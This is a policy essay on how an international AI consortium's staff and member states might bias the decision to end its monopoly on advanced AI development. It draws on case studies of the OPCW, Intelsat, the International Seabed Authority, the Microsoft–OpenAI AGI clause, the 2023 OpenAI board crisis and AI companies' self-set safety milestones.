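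The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) lost very little by confirming that all declared stockpiles had been destroyed. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no end date, and the OPCW also inspects chemical factories, helps states prepare for attacks and investigates the use of chemical weapons. In 2018 its members gave it the power to identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria. It opened a new laboratory and training centre near The Hague in May 2023, two months before the last American munition was destroyed. Its budget did not fall as the stockpiles shrank, and member states shifted its focus to preventing the weapons from returning. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, inspectors also had a large number of suspected sites in Syria to examine.

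The new work was plainly needed and member states approved it, though critics could say the organization found it in order to survive, much like those in Gray's research that replaced their original mission. Staff can more easily announce the end of a task when the announcement does not abolish their employer, so a treaty could promise the consortium a continuing role after opening, such as testing other developers' models. That role should not depend on keeping others out, and the consortium should not be able to enlarge it by finding faults.

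The OPCW has lost expertise because of its tenure limit. Even if everyone stays for the full seven years, one in seven leaves every year and the average person has only three and a half years' experience. Few people anywhere have handled live chemical weapons, and fewer do so each year now that the stockpiles are gone. The OPCW's members eventually allowed exceptions to let experienced inspectors stay, and when Syria agreed to give up its weapons in 2013, the organization had to bring back some who had left.

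A consortium with 2,000 researchers and the same rule would lose at least 285 of them a year, along with their knowledge of failures that nobody had written down. The rule would also push all the researchers to think about their next employer. They would have less reason to delay the end of exclusivity to keep their jobs, but more reason to favour firms they hoped to join, as Tabakovic and Wollmann found patent examiners did. The consortium would keep most of its expertise if it applied the limit only to its certifiers.

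## Intelsat and the International Seabed Authority: revenue and member-state pressure

The bodies that had to declare their work finished sold nothing, so any income they could lose came from governments and donors. Intelsat earned its money from customers, who had no alternative as long as it had no rivals. The International Seabed Authority (ISA), which controls mining on the seabed beyond national waters, expects large revenues only after it lets mining begin. If revenue alone drove such bodies, Intelsat would have delayed competition and the ISA would be rushing to start mining. Both predictions are partly right, but in each case some member states had more at stake than the staff.

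### Owners who were also customers and regulators

The United States set up Intelsat with a group of allies in 1964, partly to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), it held a near-monopoly on international communications satellites for more than a decade. The US began with 60.1% of the votes, but permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped its share at 40%. Voting shares followed use, so as other countries' share of the traffic grew, the US share of the votes fell to 19% by 1996.

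Each member government appointed a "signatory", usually its national telephone company or telecommunications ministry. The American signatory was Comsat, a private corporation that Congress had created. Signatories supplied Intelsat's capital, shared its profits and resold its capacity at home. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in *Competition Issues in International Satellite Communications* (1996) that 71% of signatories were also the regulators who decided which satellite companies could operate in their countries. Rival companies told GAO that some countries licensed only ground stations that used Intelsat's satellites, refused to connect other systems to the telephone network, or charged prohibitive fees for the small dishes that private systems often used.

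Intelsat's prices probably mattered less to these owners than one might expect, because each signatory's share of the profits matched its share of the use. If Intelsat overcharged its users by $100 million, a telephone company with 5% of the traffic would overpay by $5 million and get $5 million back as profit. It could make more at home, where it had a monopoly. The private satellite companies of the 1980s threatened that monopoly because they planned to sell capacity directly to large businesses that had their own cheap dishes. A signatory could therefore want to keep Intelsat's rivals out even if it cared little about Intelsat's revenue.

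### How Intelsat reviewed its own rivals

When governments negotiated Intelsat's permanent agreements, the US wanted a single global system, while France and others wanted the freedom to build regional ones. As a compromise, Article XIV(d) let members use a separate system for international public services after consulting Intelsat. Schwartz (1986), in *Pirates or Pioneers in Orbit?*, describes the procedure. The member submitted its plans and had to prove they were harmless. Intelsat's director general analysed the proposed system's services, users and expected traffic. The Board of Governors, where votes were weighted by investment, then advised the Assembly, where every member state had one vote. The Assembly had six months to state whether the system would interfere technically with Intelsat's satellites, cause Intelsat "significant economic harm" or prejudice direct links between members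 through Intelsat.

The agreements did not define significant economic harm. The American telecommunications regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), observed in a 1985 order that Intelsat judged each case on its circumstances and had no numerical threshold. The criterion also covered only harm to Intelsat, so a new system could fail it even if it would make calls cheaper for everyone. An AI treaty would have the same defect if it let the consortium keep its monopoly because ending it would lose money.

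By the mid-1980s Intelsat had reviewed six systems under this procedure, including an American maritime network, a European system proposed by 22 countries, and one for the Arab League. It found none significantly harmful. This is weak evidence of impartiality, since the sponsors were themselves members, with shares in Intelsat and votes in the Assembly. The reviewers also had easy reasons to approve. They often found that the traffic would otherwise travel over land, or that nobody would pay to send it through Intelsat. In one European case, Intelsat reasoned that the newcomer would develop a market for digital business services and bear the risk of failure. Intelsat also set time limits on some approvals.

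Private American companies were a more serious threat. Between March 1983 and May 1984, five of them applied to the FCC to offer satellite links to Europe or Latin America. Two, Orion and Cygnus, argued that the economic test did not apply to them because leasing capacity to private businesses was not a public service. The State Department disagreed. Comsat opposed both applications at the FCC. A third company, International Satellite Inc., expected to divert just over 3% of Intelsat's traffic over five to seven years and thought this too little to count as significant. In August 1984 Intelsat's director general, Richard Colino, proposed a stricter reading of the clause on direct links, under which a rival would fail if it caused price differences that made it harder for members to connect with one another. Schwartz objects that this would have made the separate test for economic harm redundant.

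President Reagan decided in November 1984 that the national interest required separate systems, but he barred them from connecting to public telephone networks, the source of most of Intelsat's revenue. An FCC official later told GAO that this restriction had seemed necessary to get the approval of Intelsat, which was opposing competition. The FCC then authorized three of the applicants on condition that they go through the Article XIV(d) consultation, according to the order published by JAXA.

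Intelsat's findings were not legally binding, and the US had said it would not follow a negative finding if it had met its obligations in good faith. Even so, the US loosened the restriction only gradually over the following decade, as Intelsat declared more and more competition harmless. The last limits were due to end on 1 January 1997. By then, American satellite companies had spent years concentrating on television and private networks. Counting Intelsat's refusals misses this effect, because these companies had given up the most valuable business before Intelsat reviewed them. If an AI consortium reported that it had never rejected an outside developer, governments would also need to know which projects developers had been afraid to propose.

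Intelsat could also let its own revenue influence the part of the review that was supposed to be technical. Columbia Communications, a small American company, leased capacity on a NASA satellite and was due to stop when Intelsat put its own satellite nearby. The leased satellite lasted longer than expected, so Columbia asked to continue. FCC officials told GAO that Intelsat considered the revenue it expected from that orbital position when it found that Columbia would cause unacceptable technical interference. In May 1996 the FCC gave Columbia temporary permission to continue because it was concerned that Intelsat had put its commercial interest before its public duties. An AI consortium could likewise let its expected losses influence a safety finding, and governments without their own experts would have trouble noticing.

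### Competition that needed no approval

Article XIV(d) applied only to satellites, so Intelsat had no say over undersea cables. Fibre-optic cables reached 37 countries in 1988 and nearly 100 in 1996, and carried telephone calls without the echo and half-second delay of a satellite link. Until 1988, the FCC had protected Intelsat by requiring AT&T, the largest American telephone company, to divide its transatlantic calls fairly evenly between cables and satellites.

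Many of the cables belonged to the same telephone monopolies that owned Intelsat. The monopolies could move calls from a satellite they partly owned to a cable they partly owned and keep their customers, which is probably why they resisted cables much less than they resisted independent satellite companies. Intelsat lost business whether calls moved to cables or to independent satellites. An AI consortium would be vulnerable to similar competition if its ban covered only large training runs and someone built equally capable systems with less computation, especially if its member states owned the companies that built them.

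Intelsat also faced more competition from other satellites. By 2000, it owned only 19 of the more than 200 commercial communications satellites in geostationary orbit (Katkin 2005, *Communication Breakdown?*). Competition pushed down its prices in rich countries. Its rules forbade charging different countries different prices for the same service, so prices also fell in poor countries, where customers had few alternatives and Intelsat could otherwise have charged much more. After the Cold War, the US also had less reason to support a satellite system as a way of winning over developing countries. Forethought concludes that Intelsat lost its intergovernmental status largely because developed countries no longer supported it.

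### From opposing rivals to seeking privatization

Intelsat's managers eventually stopped defending its original position, and in 1992 they accepted that rivals could provide every service except basic telephony without causing significant harm. A State Department official attributed such concessions to American pressure, but the organization was also adjusting to a market it could no longer control. *Coordination of a Separate Communications Satellite System Under the INTELSAT Agreements* (Hadar, 1991) had already described a new strategic plan for competition.

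By the mid-1990s, Intelsat's intergovernmental structure was hindering it as well as protecting it. Intelsat paid no tax on its earnings and could not be sued. The US forwarded its requests for orbital positions within a day or two, while the first two private international companies had waited more than five years on average for their licences. But many signatories complained that Intelsat had to serve every country at equal prices, and that its need for consensus among members made decisions too slow. In 1997 Gleason, an American telecommunications official, testified that the international satellite organizations were considering restructuring because they saw new satellites and cables as a threat.

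Intelsat's members were slower to give up the old arrangement. In 1996, GAO found too little support for dissolving Intelsat or selling all its assets, because virtually all members wanted some intergovernmental body to guarantee service. In 1998 Intelsat moved some satellites to a separate company, New Skies, and in October 1999 the member governments agreed in principle to privatize the rest. Conny Kullman, who became director general in 1998, led the organization through privatization and then became chief executive of the private company.

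In terms of the earlier numerical example, the managers' private gain from delay had shrunk and perhaps become negative. Their monopoly was already disappearing, and as a private company Intelsat could raise capital, choose its customers more freely and pay its executives more. Kullman may simply have believed that privatization was the only way to save the business. As with the chemical weapons inspectors, the change did not abolish his employer. An AI consortium's managers would have the same reasons to give up exclusivity only after the consortium had lost much of its technical lead, and its ban on outside development would be intended to prevent that loss.

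### An outside judge with market power

The US Congress passed the Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act, or ORBIT Act, in March 2000. Katkin says the Act mandated privatization, although Intelsat's members had already agreed to it. The Act's main contribution was to set conditions and have someone outside Intelsat judge whether Intelsat had met them. If the privatized company fell short, the FCC could restrict its business in the US, the largest market in the world.

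The Act changed who owned Intelsat and also removed its power to judge competitors. OpenJurist's *47 USC 763a* reproduces the condition that removed this power. The condition bars anyone from using technical coordination to impair competition, and it requires coordination to follow the procedures of the International Telecommunication Union instead of Article XIV(d).

The FCC told Congress that it had worked to ensure that Intelsat privatized in a way that helped competition. In August 2000 it granted conditional licences to the future private company. Intelsat stopped being an intergovernmental organization on 18 July 2001 (FCC 2002). Private investors bought its satellites in 2005 for $5 billion.

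The FCC did not answer to Intelsat or its signatories, and it had written criteria and a credible penalty. It also did not depend on Intelsat's engineers, since it had regulated satellite companies for decades. These are considerable advantages over the arrangements in the AI proposals. But the FCC had a reason to favour rapid opening, because it belonged to a government whose companies were among Intelsat's main competitors. The Act required Intelsat to sell shares to the public, to dilute the old owners' control, but Congress postponed the deadline several times and in 2004 accepted a private sale instead.

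Developing countries feared that a private owner would abandon them, so the members kept a small treaty body, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO), to make sure that Intelsat continued to serve every country. ITSO owns no satellites and depends on Intelsat for money. Its director general complained that the company had set the funding arbitrarily, at much less than their agreement required. ITSO (2025) calls this its principal vulnerability. Katkin considered the possibility that ITSO would close in 2013, but it still exists. ITSO (2026) lists among its strengths creative services "not necessarily specified in the ITSO Agreement", such as training programmes. If an AI treaty kept a similar watchdog after the monopoly ended, the watchdog would need funding that the former monopolist could not reduce.

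### Royalties that start with mining

The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea declares the minerals of the international seabed to be the common heritage of mankind. The International Seabed Authority (ISA), based in Jamaica, administers them under the Convention and a 1994 agreement. It has about 170 members, including the European Union but not the United States. *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* (Alberts and Alegría) reports that the ISA has spent 25 years issuing exploration licences. No company has applied to it for permission to mine commercially, and nobody has begun commercial seabed mining anywhere.

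Like the consortium, the ISA must decide when others can safely start a dangerous activity. But the ISA would keep its exclusive right after mining began, and that right would become far more valuable. We should therefore expect it to lean towards letting mining start too early.

Negotiators have not settled what miners would pay. One option they have discussed is a royalty of 2% of the metal's value in the first years and 6% afterwards. If a mine produced metal worth $1 billion a year, the ISA would receive $20 million a year at first and $60 million a year later. Its current budget is somewhat over $10 million a year and comes mostly from members' contributions and contractors' fees. A single mine could therefore cover the whole budget and end the ISA's dependence on its members' annual contributions. Under the 1994 agreement, members need to contribute only until the ISA has enough income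 of its own.

Most member states would gain very little. If the ISA kept $12 million of the $60 million and divided the rest equally, each of 170 members would receive about $280,000 a year. The ISA would probably give poorer countries more, but even several times that sum would hardly affect a national budget. A state that sponsored the mining company would have much more to gain. Companies need a sponsoring government to get an ISA contract. The small Pacific state of Nauru sponsors a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company and would receive payments once production began.

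### Nauru sets a deadline

The 1994 agreement lets a state demand rules for commercial mining if a company it sponsors intends to apply. The ISA's 36-member Council then has two years to adopt them. If it misses the deadline, it must still consider an application and "provisionally approve" it under the Convention and whatever rules exist. Lawyers disagree about whether this wording obliges the Council to approve the application. Nauru invoked the provision in June 2021, and the two years ended in July 2023.

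Other voting rules in the agreement also favour approval. Once the ISA's Legal and Technical Commission recommends an application, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of several interest groups. If the Council does not act within a set period, normally 60 days, the application counts as approved. The US Supreme Court ruled out this kind of silent consent in the dental board case.

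The deadline put less pressure on governments than its wording suggests. In July 2023 the Council still had no rules, and it agreed to keep negotiating, with 2025 as a target. It also took the position that nobody should mine commercially until the rules were ready. It missed the 2025 target too. Opposition grew, and Alberts and Alegría now count 46 countries that have called for restraint because of possible environmental damage, the need for more research and the lack of international rules. Nauru's demand may have helped its opponents by making a distant question urgent.

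The members never had to settle what the rule meant, because The Metals Company did not submit a mining application to the ISA. If the company had applied, a minority of the Council might have been enough to let mining begin before the regulations were finished. A similar clause in an AI treaty would let a single member with a company waiting to enter trigger the deadline, and a deadlock among the others could then end exclusivity.

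### The accusations against the secretary-general

While Michael Lodge, a British lawyer, was the ISA's secretary-general from 2017 to 2024, critics accused him and his staff of favouring mining companies. In August 2022 The New York Times reported that the ISA had given mining executives connected with The Metals Company data on valuable areas reserved for developing countries. The exchanges began in 2007, before Lodge took office, and the ISA denied sharing data improperly. In March 2023 Franziska Brantner, a German government official, wrote to Lodge accusing him of taking sides against governments that wanted to slow the approval of mining. He called the accusation baseless and said the secretariat was neutral.

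These disputes do not show that the prospect of royalties influenced Lodge. His salary did not depend on them, and the Convention requires the ISA to organize mining as well as protect the sea. A secretary-general who thought that mining was necessary, or that the treaty required progress, might have acted the same way. The founders of an AI consortium should therefore consider more than pay, because they could create a similar bias by giving the certifier a mandate to bring the benefits of AI to the world quickly.

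The member states could simply replace Lodge at an election. He sought a third term in 2024, nominated by Kiribati, which had sponsored a seabed mining contractor. In August the Assembly instead elected Leticia Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer who had promised more transparency, by 79 votes to 34. She took office in January 2025. This result was possible because each member had one vote and most had no mining company to protect.

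### A licence from outside the ISA

In April 2025 President Trump ordered American agencies to speed up licensing of seabed mining in international waters under a 1980 US law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act. The Metals Company's American subsidiary applied within days. Carvalho objected that no state could authorize mining there outside the ISA. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the American licences, told Alberts and Alegría that the US regards such mining as a freedom of the high seas, subject to reasonable regard for other states' interests.

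American applicants have moved much faster than the ISA did. In the main area of interest, between Hawaii and Mexico, companies have sought or received US rights to an area about half as large as the area the ISA has designated for mining. They filed most of the applications within about a year and a half. Some claims overlap with areas under ISA contracts or areas the ISA holds in reserve, partly for developing countries. The Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) notes that companies mining under American authority face growing legal risks, which may deter some investors.

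NOAA changed its rules in January 2026 so that a company could apply for exploration and commercial mining together. In September, two conservation groups sued over the first exploration application that NOAA certified under the new policy, which came from a subsidiary of The Metals Company. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) says that NOAA failed to publish the relevant material, including studies of the likely effects. The center is one of the two groups, and its release gives only their side.

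The more important decision was still pending in November. Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026) reported that the company expected a decision by mid-December on its application for an exploration licence and a commercial mining permit. According to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026), a favourable decision would certify the application but not yet allow mining, and NOAA would then prepare an environmental impact statement and invite further comments.

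Van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months* reports that Erik Noble, a senior NOAA official, told an industry conference that the agency would certify its first commercial mining application within two months and issue its first permit within 12 months. He added that faster permits would not mean abandoning environmental standards, and that NOAA's mandate includes facilitating commerce. His promise is hard to reconcile with an open review, because NOAA had not yet begun the environmental impact statement that the permit is supposed to depend on. NOAA does not depend on the ISA or its royalties, but its own government has announced that it wants mining to begin. Members of an AI consortium could likewise choose a certifier independent of the consortium and still get a decision as biased as the consortium's own.

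### When members correct a bias and when they cause it

The US pressed for opening in both cases, which helped its own companies. With Intelsat, this pressure countered owners and managers who had reasons to delay, so it probably brought the outcome closer to the public interest. At the ISA, expected royalties had already created a bias towards haste, and US pressure added to it just after the other members had replaced the secretary-general. Whether a powerful member corrects a secretariat therefore depends less on its motives than on whether its interests conflict with those of the staff.

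A member's share of an organization's income affects whether it would gain from opening the market to competitors. Suppose that opening it would cost the organization $100 million in profit. A member with a 19% share, which the US held in Intelsat in 1996, would lose $19 million, so it would gain overall if its own companies earned more than that from the change. With the 52% share that Forethought's draft treaty would give the US, those companies would have to earn more than $52 million. The US is not a member of the ISA, so it would lose no royalties if mining took place outside the Authority, and even a small benefit to American companies could justify such mining financially. These comparisons leave out security and diplomacy, which might matter more to a government deciding about AI.

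Smaller members can correct a bias when they have equal votes, little money at stake and a decision they can understand, such as whom to elect. They did this at the ISA in 2024. Intelsat's members also had one vote each in the Assembly, but about 70% of the signatories regulated their own markets and shared in Intelsat's profits, so equal votes gave rival companies little protection.

Opening too early would also be harder to reverse at the ISA than at Intelsat. If governments had opened satellite communications too early, some countries might have lost affordable service, but governments could have paid to restore it. Mining could damage seabed life for decades or longer. A treaty that let one impatient state force a decision to overcome delay would therefore have been useful at Intelsat but could be dangerous at the ISA. Opening advanced AI early would probably be at least as hard to reverse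 as seabed mining, and a state outside the consortium could do it without a vote, as the US is trying to do on the seabed.

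## AI companies that judge their own milestones

Microsoft and OpenAI have already tried to make exclusive rights to AI depend on a declaration by one of them. From 2019 to April 2026, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended partly on whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI itself had the power to declare.

Declaring AGI would have ended Microsoft's exclusive right, so OpenAI had a reason to declare it early and Microsoft had a reason to insist that it was still far away. A consortium would have the opposite incentive from OpenAI, because its declaration would end its own exclusive right. The case is therefore weak evidence of how long a consortium would delay, but it does show what happens to a capability test when a lot of money depends on it.

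### The power to declare AGI

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, OpenAI (2019) announced that it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies" to pay for its research, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. The deal would not cover AGI. According to *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent*, this exclusion was meant to prevent commercial exploitation or abuse of emerging AI capabilities.

The announcement described AGI as a system that could master a field to the level of a world expert, and master more fields than any one human. OpenAI's charter, published a year earlier, defined it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A model that knew more physics, law and medicine than anyone alive might meet the first description but fail the second because it couldn't manage a building site. TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI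 was just revealed* reproduces a report in The Verge that the contract, which became public in a 2026 trial, used the charter's definition. That definition still leaves room for dispute over how to weigh different kinds of work and whether "most" means 51% or 90%.

OpenAI's nonprofit board, which then had six members, would decide whether a system was AGI. Once it decided that one was, VentureBeat reported, Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover that system. Fortune described the same power in May 2024. The independent directors held no shares in OpenAI, so they probably had less at stake personally than the company did, but OpenAI was still judging its own milestone.

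### A profit test and an unpublished paper

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft added a second test for AGI to their contract without disclosing it. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by The Information that OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. According to Steven Levy in WIRED's *Microsoft and OpenAI's AGI Fight Is Bigger Than a Contract* (2025), the contract called this "sufficient AGI", and OpenAI could meet the test by showing that its models would earn the money, even if they hadn't yet. Microsoft had to agree that OpenAI had met the test but could not object unreasonably, and a court might have had to settle a dispute.

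This profit figure depended on a forecast, even though it looks more objective than a definition of intelligence. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029. The figure may also have been rising. California Insider describes a Microsoft board memo from January 2023 that set a target return of $92 billion, due to grow with inflation and by a further 20% a year from 2025. If the AGI test followed this target, four annual increases would have raised it to about $191 billion, before inflation.

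The profit test made a declaration easier for Microsoft to accept, because Microsoft would lose its rights only when OpenAI could afford to pay Microsoft's full return. Governments could copy this in a consortium by ending exclusivity once the members had earned an agreed profit. Members would then have less reason to delay, but the date would depend on sales, not on whether other developers were ready.

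A published scale of AI progress would have made a declaration of AGI easier to check. OpenAI already used a five-level scale ending with AI that could do the work of a whole organization. AGI was not one of the levels, and Fortune (2024) asked where superintelligence belonged on the scale. WIRED's *OpenAI's Unreleased AGI Paper Could Complicate Microsoft Negotiations* (2025) reported a dispute inside OpenAI over an unpublished research paper called "Five Levels of General AI Capabilities". People familiar with the paper told WIRED that its specific claims about future capabilities could have made it harder for OpenAI to declare AGI later. OpenAI replied that the levels were an early attempt at terminology and that the document was not a scientific research paper.

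Both accounts may be true, since an unfinished paper can also be inconvenient. Either way, not publishing the paper left OpenAI freer to decide what AGI meant. A treaty should therefore require a consortium to publish its scale before anyone knows what level each system will reach.

OpenAI never declared AGI under the clause, but *AI Bromance Turns Turbulent* notes that the possibility of a declaration gave it leverage to renegotiate. Microsoft worried about a premature declaration, according to Windows Central, and could have sued for bad faith, though a lawsuit might have taken years. Microsoft had leverage too. In June 2025, The Decoder cited a report that Microsoft was withholding approval of OpenAI's corporate restructuring because it wanted the clause removed. A consortium's director could likewise use the timing of a certificate to bargain for a larger budget or a better role after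 opening, without making a false declaration.

### A panel that could reject a declaration but not make one

The companies settled the restructuring in October 2025 with a new agreement under which a panel of independent experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Six months later they removed the panel's role. The table compares the terms that OpenAI (2025) and OpenAI (2026) announced.

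| Term | October 2025 | 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who determines AGI | OpenAI declares it and the panel verifies it | No one needs to |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights | Last until AGI | End; the licence becomes non-exclusive |
| Microsoft's licence for models and products | Through 2032, including models after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
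| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The October agreement made less depend on the declaration of AGI, since Microsoft would keep using OpenAI's models afterward. This kind of remedy follows from Laffont and Tirole's model. But a lot of money still depended on the declaration. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI had revenue of $40 billion a year and paid a fifth of it to Microsoft. If the panel had verified AGI three years before the payments would otherwise have ended, OpenAI would have saved $24 billion.

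The restructuring also gave the nonprofit that controls OpenAI a direct interest in such savings. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit now holds ordinary shares, so it gains in proportion to any rise in the company's value. It owns about a quarter of the company, and its share of the $24 billion would be worth roughly $6 billion on paper. *Our structure* describes the shares as a way to align long-term incentives, but they also gave the nonprofit a reason to favor declaring AGI sooner.

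OpenAI also had at least one reason to delay declaring AGI. The October agreement let Microsoft pursue AGI by itself, but if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property before a declaration, its models would be subject to compute thresholds. A declaration would apparently have lifted those thresholds, and OpenAI would then have faced a stronger competitor using OpenAI's inventions.

Under the announced terms, the panel could act only after OpenAI made a declaration. This was a sensible safeguard against OpenAI's likely bias, because the panel could reject a premature claim. A consortium that profited from exclusivity could avoid review by never making a declaration, so its panel would need the power to start a review itself.

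The companies also did not announce the panel's members or criteria, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* complained. The article concluded that the companies with the most at stake would still make the decision. This goes too far, since the panel might have turned out to be independent, but nobody outside the companies could have known whether it would be. Both chief executives had already disparaged the milestone that the panel was supposed to verify. Sam Altman of OpenAI had called AGI "not a super useful term", and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had called claiming to have reached it "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

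The panel is not known to have ruled on anything. According to Willison, the companies said on 27 February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. Two months later they agreed that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the clause no longer had any effect. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reached the same conclusion and added that OpenAI no longer has any formal duty to announce AGI.

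The companies might have dropped the clause even if AGI had been perfectly defined. In Exame's view, Microsoft wanted to escape an abstract definition that would be hard to prove, but OpenAI also wanted to sell through other cloud providers and prepare for a stock-market listing. The Indian Express' *How Amazon may have pushed Microsoft into backing OpenAI years before ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI announced a deal with Amazon's cloud business a day after the agreement.

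Fixed dates suited the two companies because a badly chosen date would only move money from one to the other. But if a consortium's exclusivity ended too early, other developers might start building systems that nobody could yet make safe.

### Declaring AGI when nothing depends on it

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 129 days after the April agreement. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to an Axios report quoted in Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. He said that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract, called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", and said he personally thought OpenAI had reached it. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes AI chips, also said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man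 specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence.

The newsletter Tech Trenches suggests that the contract explains the timing. It notes that the launch materials left out OpenAI's results on GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. GDPval comes closer to the charter's definition of AGI than the mathematics and puzzle scores OpenAI published. But the arrival of a much stronger model is a simpler explanation for the new claim. If money had been the main motive, OpenAI would also have had more reason to declare AGI before April, while a declaration could still have ended its payments.

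Brockman's remark was unofficial, and it could be vague because nobody had to act on it. Under the October agreement, a claim like this would have gone to the panel, and Microsoft's lawyers would have asked which test Astra had passed. Governments should therefore give little weight to a consortium leader's public remarks about progress and rely on formal declarations instead, because someone has the right to contest them.

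### When the staff threatened to leave

The nonprofit board lost control of OpenAI for a few days in November 2023, in a dispute that had nothing to do with declaring AGI. On 17 November the directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it although he had voted for the dismissal. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors left.

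Many employees had a large financial stake in the result. OpenAI had been about to let them sell shares to investors at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt. It went ahead after his return.

Microsoft made the threat to leave much more credible. By the morning after Altman's dismissal, it had set up a subsidiary for OpenAI's staff, and it planned to buy the shares of anyone who joined, according to testimony reported in NDTV's *Satya Nadella Proud Of OpenAI Investment Amid Elon Musk's Lawsuit*. One of OpenAI's co-founders estimated the cost at about $25 billion. Divided equally among the staff, that would be more than $30 million each, though some held far more shares than others. Nadella testified that he had been "very worried" employees would leave "en masse", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI board drama, ‘amateur city’*.

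Loyalty is a serious rival explanation. Many employees admired Altman, the board had given them almost no reasons for dismissing him, and they may have believed that the company's collapse would harm its mission. Some may also have signed out of fear. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Altman, said in a 2024 interview that staff had been led to believe the company would be destroyed unless he returned. Some employees told Business Insider in December 2023 that they had felt pressured to sign and had not wanted to work for Microsoft.

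The number of signatures is weak evidence for choosing between these explanations. Employees who signed would probably either see Altman return and the share sale go ahead, or get a job at Microsoft, while anyone who refused might be left with worthless shares in a nearly empty company. Once employees expected most of their colleagues to sign, signing was the safe choice whether they cared about Altman, the mission or the money. Data on whether employees with few shares signed less often or later than those with many would be better evidence, but nobody has published that comparison.

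A consortium's staff could still threaten to stop working, but their threat would be weaker while exclusivity lasted because no other company could legally employ them to do the same work. A member state considering leaving the consortium could also play Microsoft's role by offering them a laboratory and generous pay. Staff could use that offer to block a director who wanted to end the monopoly, or to remove one who wanted to continue it. The drafters of a treaty that relied on a few independent directors would therefore need to consider who could make those directors resign.

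Microsoft also influenced who replaced the directors. Slashdot's *The Microsoft-OpenAI Files*, which summarizes GeekWire's investigation of court documents, reports that Altman, Nadella and two other Microsoft executives discussed prospective board members in a group chat before Altman returned. Bret Taylor, who now chairs the foundation, said that the outgoing board technically appointed the new one, California Insider reported. Still, Microsoft had helped to vet the people who could end its rights by declaring AGI. There is no evidence that Microsoft was thinking about the clause, and a frightened investor would want a say anyway. But an AI treaty could bar member states that profit from exclusivity from choosing the certifier, even in an emergency.

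### Pauses, pledges and a research intern

AI companies also set conditions for themselves that no other company can enforce by contract. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had pledged not to continue developing more powerful models without adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company therefore judges its own safety and competitive position, and it can change the rule if those judgments become inconvenient.

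One reasonable defence of this change is that the world may be no safer if one careful company stops while less careful ones continue. A consortium without lawful competitors could not use this argument, but it could cite other reasons, such as the number of patients waiting for a new medicine, to weaken a condition it had written for itself. Only a requirement that someone else approve any change to the condition would prevent that.

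After dropping the pledge, Anthropic delayed the start of training for new advanced models by six weeks and told TechCrunch that the decision had nothing to do with any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The company thus slowed down in the same year that it dropped the pledge, so a written commitment may be a poor predictor of what the company that made it will do.

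On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Altman had promised to reach this milestone by that month. But Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention.

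OpenAI chose the milestone, the deadline and the measurements, and an outsider who doubted the result would have nothing to repeat. The claim came exactly on time, which is a little suspicious, like the pollution readings in Gujarat that fell just below the legal limit. But a single claim doesn't form a pattern, and teams often finish just before a deadline. The interventions don't disprove the claim either, because the definition allows for human help. OpenAI's next goal is a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. The Decoder reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, plan to "define what that means" when the time comes. The sunset condition would not constrain a consortium that could define its final milestone on the day it was due.

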